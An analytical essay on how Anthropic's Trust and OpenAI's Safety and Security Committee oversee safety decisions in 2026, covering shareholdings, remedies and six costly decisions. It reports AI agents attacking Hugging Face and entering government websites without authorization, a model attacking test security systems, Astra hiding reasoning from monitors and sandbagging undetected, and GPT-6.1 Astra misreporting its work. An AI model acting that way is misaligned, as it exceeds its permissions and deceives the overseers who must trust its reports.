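A salaried employee usually wants her company to be stable, because she could lose her job if it took a big risk and failed. But an AI researcher with valuable shares gains a great deal if the risk pays off, and can easily find another job if it doesn't. Investors who supply computing power have a similar interest.

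Taking shares away from overseers stops them from wanting the same thing as the staff and suppliers, but it doesn't make those groups less powerful. If Anthropic's trustees tried to stop a lucrative release, they would face about 5,300 employees, many of whom own shares. The trustees would have no financial reason to give in, but they might still do so to save the company.

The law review chapter suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals, with a body like the Trust judging whether the company has met them. A trustee who owned shares would be a poor judge of this, so having no stake is a clear advantage here. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually last about three years, while some dangers could take longer to appear.

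Another suggestion is to borrow money on unusual terms, such as a low interest rate in return for shares if the company abandoned its mission. The company could then pay staff and suppliers in cash, and existing shareholders would have a reason to protect the mission, because issuing new shares would reduce the value of their own. However, few investors would want to lend on these terms.

Anthropic is no longer short of cash, so it could offer new staff an extra $1 million a year instead of shares. Paying that to every employee would cost about $5.3 billion a year, less than a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. However, the most ambitious researchers might prefer a rival that still offered shares. Existing employees would also keep their shares, so the pressure on overseers would fade only slowly.

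### What closeness is good for

A researcher with a worrying result is more likely to mention it to a trustee she knows and likes than to a stranger who brings a lawyer. Overseers who keep their distance may therefore learn less. The law review chapter speculates that OpenAI's old board misjudged the reaction to Altman's dismissal partly because its members were so removed from employees' daily work.

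Some research also finds benefits in friendly boards. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes some studies that find harm and others that present these boards as encouraging innovation. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that companies with more co-opted directors innovated more, apparently because managers were less afraid of losing their jobs if a risky project failed. At an AI company, that security could help a chief executive admit that a model had failed its tests, but it could also encourage her to build a more powerful model than she could control.

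The Trust's breadth has advantages too. A group of only alignment researchers might share blind spots and know little about running a large organisation. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis and has seen what happens when experts are too confident in their models of risk. But a five-member body could include both him and two people who can question a safety test.

About half of Dutch supervisors came from the financial industry, because the regulators needed their knowledge. In the Dutch survey, identifying with the sector was associated with lower performance only among supervisors who didn't identify strongly with their own profession. If the result is right, an overseer can be close to the company without performing worse, as long as she also feels part of a group with different standards. Bank supervisors have their own colleagues and training, whereas Anthropic's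 trustees have only the other trustees as a professional group.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would reduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Own staff and budget | Reliance on managers to explain the evidence | The company might cut the budget |
| Outside evaluators who report directly to overseers | Selective reporting of tests | They still need the company's permission to test its models |
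| A single long term | Fear of losing the seat | More time to grow close to managers |
| Appointment by outsiders | Managers' influence over who serves | Outsiders may have political aims |
| Published reasons | Unexamined beliefs | Some evidence has to stay secret |

Hiring staff would probably help most per dollar. Veltrop and de Haan cite a 1979 study by Berry, which found that regulatory commissions with larger budgets and stricter recruitment were less prone to capture. Twenty researchers at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, a little under twice what the Trust now receives from Anthropic. The researchers would also give part-time overseers colleagues who didn't work for the company. To protect the budget, Anthropic could commit the money several years in advance.

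thezvi reports that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company. They would be far more useful to the Trust if they sent it their findings at the same time as they sent them to managers. The trustees should also have to agree before Anthropic could replace an evaluator. Otherwise an evaluator who wanted to keep the contract would have a reason to please the people whose models she was testing.

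The right length of term is less obvious. Trustees serve for one year at a time, and the law review chapter suggests that this leaves them little time to become loyal to managers. But it also cites research finding that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners, and a trustee who might leave next year is unlikely to feel that way. A single term of five or six years would give trustees time to learn the subject and no reason to seek anyone's approval for a second term.

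Having outsiders appoint overseers has the best evidence, because directors in Coles and colleagues' study who owed nothing to the chief executive seemed to supervise that executive better. Anthropic could let a national academy of sciences choose one or two trustees. They couldn't outvote the others, but they could ask questions that trustees who had all chosen one another might not think of. Governments could also choose overseers, but they might want their country's leading AI company to win the race even more than its managers do.

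Recording reasons, as Not For Private Gain proposed for the SSC, would do more to counter a shared belief if overseers also wrote down what evidence would have changed their decision. They could publish this a few months after a release, leaving out details that would help criminals. Anyone could then see if they kept approving models after getting results they had said would stop them.

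## What the overseers did when safety was costly

Neither Anthropic's Trust nor OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) appears to publish reasons for its decisions, so outsiders have to judge those decisions from company announcements, testimony and the press. In 2026 the two companies made at least six decisions in which safety conflicted with money or speed. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause dangerous work and refused demands from the US Department of Defense. OpenAI paused training twice, released a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and held back that model's successor.

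### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. Anthropic originally promised to add stricter safeguards if a model gained a dangerous ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and to pause if it couldn't add them in time. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which doesn't contain the promise to pause.

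Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, a RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

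The timing suggests that this was a real problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped this requirement, which Anthropic might soon have had to meet. The company did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it kept all its existing safeguards.

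The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund doubt that the company would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. But they also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

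The change probably made the overseers' job harder. Before it, a trustee who wanted a delay could have pointed to a public promise, and managers who disagreed would have had to explain why they were breaking it or why the footnote applied. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this doesn't give trustees a commitment they can hold managers to.

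Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. The original policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. If that rule still applied, the trustees had a chance to object, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention them.

### What the Trust gained from the new policy

Version 3.0 also gave the trustees a say over some Risk Reports, which Anthropic must now publish every three to six months. Each report explains the dangers of Anthropic's models and why the company is going ahead with them. According to Williams and Freund, the board and the Trust must both approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. A company could use marginal risk to argue that releasing a dangerous model does little harm because a rival is about to release one just as bad.

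Overseers who believe their company has to stay in the lead will find that argument attractive, so it makes sense to require approval from people who own no shares. If the trustees refused, Anthropic would presumably have to justify the release without citing its rivals, change the policy, or break it. This requirement is closer to a veto than the Trust's power to replace directors. But it is weaker than the SSC's contractual right to halt a release, because the RSP is voluntary and Anthropic issued four versions of it between February and May 2026.

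Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, went further. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The briefings give the trustees some of the information they lacked, although managers still prepare them. It makes sense for people without a financial stake to approve the reviewers, since a manager with shares might prefer a lenient one.

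The trustees' right to request a review could matter a good deal, because the policy otherwise requires one only for extremely capable models whose reports Anthropic has heavily redacted. In February the company said that none of its models yet needed one. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy doesn't show whether the trustees have used this right.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the time to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and raise its standards for how models behave. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

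OpenAI could still sell its existing models during the pause in training, so it lost time and the use of some computers more than immediate revenue. The new monitoring may cost more in the long run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead at about 20%. If that means a fifth more computing for each monitored task, a job that used to need 100 hours of chip time would need 120, and the extra computing would continue long after the pause ended.

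In September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. It again paused training of its most advanced models. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The second pause came less than a month after the big run restarted, which suggests that OpenAI restarted too early or fixed too little, unless the newly disclosed incidents all happened before the August improvements. An overseer should check the decision about when to restart, because managers who have kept expensive computers idle will be keen to believe that the problem is solved.

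David Robinson, a safety lead who resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI, thinks the problem runs deeper than any single incident. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says OpenAI's habit of releasing models and learning from the results worked for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. He wants the kind of redundancy found in commercial aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. This is one person's view, but he saw the company's safety work from the inside.

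*Path to Astra* doesn't mention the SSC in its account of the August pause. The committee's power over training is less clear than its power over releases, so managers may have had to make both decisions themselves.

### Releasing a model at the "Critical" level

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached this level, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

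OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and added monitoring to the released model, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". It warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Withholding the model would presumably have cost OpenAI a lot more than these precautions did.

An overseer would have found the evidence hard to weigh. In one test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59%, and OpenAI has further safeguards to catch some of the rest.

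However, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra was better at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI replies that this happened mainly when researchers asked for it, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. But Astra may instead have become better at hiding its misbehaviour, and it is difficult to tell which is true.

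Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model's safety, to expand on the limits of these tests. The revised version cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. The correction was sensible, but it would have been more useful to an overseer before the release.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the process may have changed. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* describes what the committee did. But the committee could have stopped the release, so if its chair, Zico Kolter, received the information he was entitled to, it let the release go ahead. The committee may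 also have influenced the timing, since OpenAI had delayed parts of the work for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and telling users what it had done.

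Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, called taking the extra time a good decision. But in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she asked whether the public could trust any of these companies to act safely when a competitor was close behind.

This decision looks more like a sacrifice than the others, because OpenAI had a model nearly ready to sell. But it gave up only an improvement, since it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. There was also a commercial reason to wait. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessors about what it had done. Customers won't pay for long for an assistant that misreports its work, so a director who cared only about the share price might also have held the model back.

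ITPro also points out that most of the year's incidents happened during OpenAI's internal testing rather than in customer use. OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Cancelling a release prevents customers from doing harm with a model, but it doesn't protect the public if the model escapes during testing.

### Why a silent record is weak evidence

The sixth decision, Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's demands, also dates from February. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA discusses it in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract LexBlog published. The table compares the refusal with the other five decisions.

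| Decision in 2026 | What it cost | Who made it | Overseers' recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Some people's trust in its promises | Anthropic; Karnofsky led the rewrite | The announcement mentions none |
| Anthropic refuses Defense Department demands (February) | A risk to its survival, in Goldblatt's view | Anthropic's leadership | Goldblatt credits the leader, not the structure |
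| OpenAI pauses training (disclosed in August) | Two weeks of some advanced training, and longer for large runs | OpenAI | No public record |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra (September) | Computing for monitoring, and limits on hacking work | OpenAI | The SSC did not halt it; the announcements mention no other part |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | Progress on its most advanced models | OpenAI | No public record |
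| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Sales of an improved model | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | No public record |

An active overseer could easily leave a record like this. Managers who expect the SSC to refuse a release may withdraw the plan before the committee votes. A company may also prefer to credit a delay to its own caution than admit that somebody forced it to wait. Boards normally meet in private, and they have good reason to when they are discussing how a model could attack computers.

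Fortune (2025) quotes Kolter as saying that his committee considers the whole range of safety issues, from weapons to users' mental health. But according to Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*, he has declined to say whether it ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality. In his 2026 testimony he mentioned two delays but didn't connect them with any of the decisions in the table, so they show that the committee sometimes acts, but not that it acted in those cases.

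Four announcements in a row left out the SSC, but we can't tell from this whether it was active, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the company would mention an active committee. If it would do so in one announcement out of five, there is about a 41% chance that four in a row would leave the committee out, even if it had played a part in every decision. If the company would mention it half the time, the chance falls to about 6%, and the omissions would give some reason to suspect that the committee was inactive.

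The Trust's public statements also reveal little about what the trustees thought of giving up the pledge to pause. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January, a month before that happened, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, explained that it needed leaders who understood AI's effect on the balance of power between nations. His statement, quoted in CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, gives an idea of whom the trustees want as colleagues.

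The Foundation did take one visible step when it put Paul Christiano on its board and the SSC. He joined six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, too late to vote on it, but he was a member during the September pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the SSC has given outsiders very little to judge. It could give them more without revealing secrets by publishing each year how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and stopped.

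### Conviction or structure?

Goldblatt argues that OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to the Defense Department because their leaders' convictions differed in strength, not because the companies were designed differently. OpenAI had a more elaborate structure than Anthropic but did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic's leader was willing to take an "existential commercial risk". If Goldblatt is right, the choice of chief executive matters more than whether overseers own shares.

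Goldblatt also explains why OpenAI's structure might not have helped. Its safeguards operate at formal checkpoints, such as a model release, but commercial pressure can build for years without triggering one. A government can also compel a company in ways no private overseer can resist. And Delaware law lets a company protect its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which he thinks shields the choices that a company with a mission most needs to police.

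The point about checkpoints is persuasive. A government can make new demands about a model that is already on sale, and the SSC might then have nothing to vote on. But in that case the dispute didn't really test whether the committee's members would give way. It may show that the SSC's remit is too narrow.

Conviction is also hard to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Both chief executives claim to have it. In Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman says he would be happy to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now", and Dario Amodei makes similar promises. If people think Amodei has more conviction mainly because Anthropic refused the government, they can't use his conviction to explain the refusal.

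Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the same month, and under the same leader, that it refused the Defense Department's demands, which makes the theory harder to apply. Conviction could explain both decisions if Amodei believed that Anthropic had to stay at the front of the industry and should never agree to certain demands, but a theory this flexible could explain almost any decision.

Anthropic's structure may also have made it easier for Amodei to act on his beliefs. In February 2026, directors chosen by the Trust probably held half the seats on the company's board, and investors had elected only one director. A chief executive whose board answered mainly to investors might have shared his views and still given in to keep her job. The two explanations are hard to separate because Amodei and his co-founders set up the Trust, so their beliefs could have produced both the structure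 and the refusal.

The evidence on financial stakes is mixed. As critics of such stakes would expect, Anthropic, whose outside overseers own no shares, resisted, and OpenAI, whose Foundation owns a stake worth well over $100 billion, did not visibly resist. But the pattern is reversed among the companies' leaders. Amodei owned nearly 2% of Anthropic and had a great deal to lose, while Altman held no OpenAI shares directly. Owning valuable shares evidently doesn't always make a leader cautious about offending a powerful customer.

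OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a model even when the body that controls it would lose money. Two companies are too few to show how often this happens, and comparing them can't show what caused it, because Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their leaders, their overseers' powers and their recent accidents as well as in who owns shares. Comparing OpenAI with itself helps a little. It released one model at the beginning of September and held back another at the end, under the same chief executive and nearly the same structure. The test results and the newly disclosed incidents can explain that difference, but conviction and ownership can't easily do so.

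Even if conviction mattered most in February, relying on it alone would be unwise. Robinson's comparison with aviation applies to governance too. A chief executive can retire, change her mind or be wrong, and a company that depends on her judgment has no second check. Goldblatt concedes that structure can make failures visible and costly, and expose them to outside response.

### How much the caution really cost

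Neither the two pauses nor the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have alarmed investors. OpenAI's valuation rose by nearly half between March and November, and the Foundation's stake gained roughly $85 billion in value. The stake might have gained more without the delays, but the delays did not leave the directors' charity poorer. One possible drawback was a later stock market listing. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reported on 12 September that OpenAI would delay its listing, though the company may have had other reasons.

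Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's demands didn't ruin it either. Hindustan Times reports that when the company listed in November, it sold shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. The share price rose more than 34% on the first day, valuing the company at around $2 trillion.

None of the six decisions put overseers in the position of OpenAI's old board in 2023, when staff and investors were about to lose large sums. The overseers' willingness to accept a very expensive delay remains largely untested. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its models safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Public shareholders can now sell as soon as Anthropic announces a delay, and its managers, employees and most of its directors will see in the share price what the delay has cost them.
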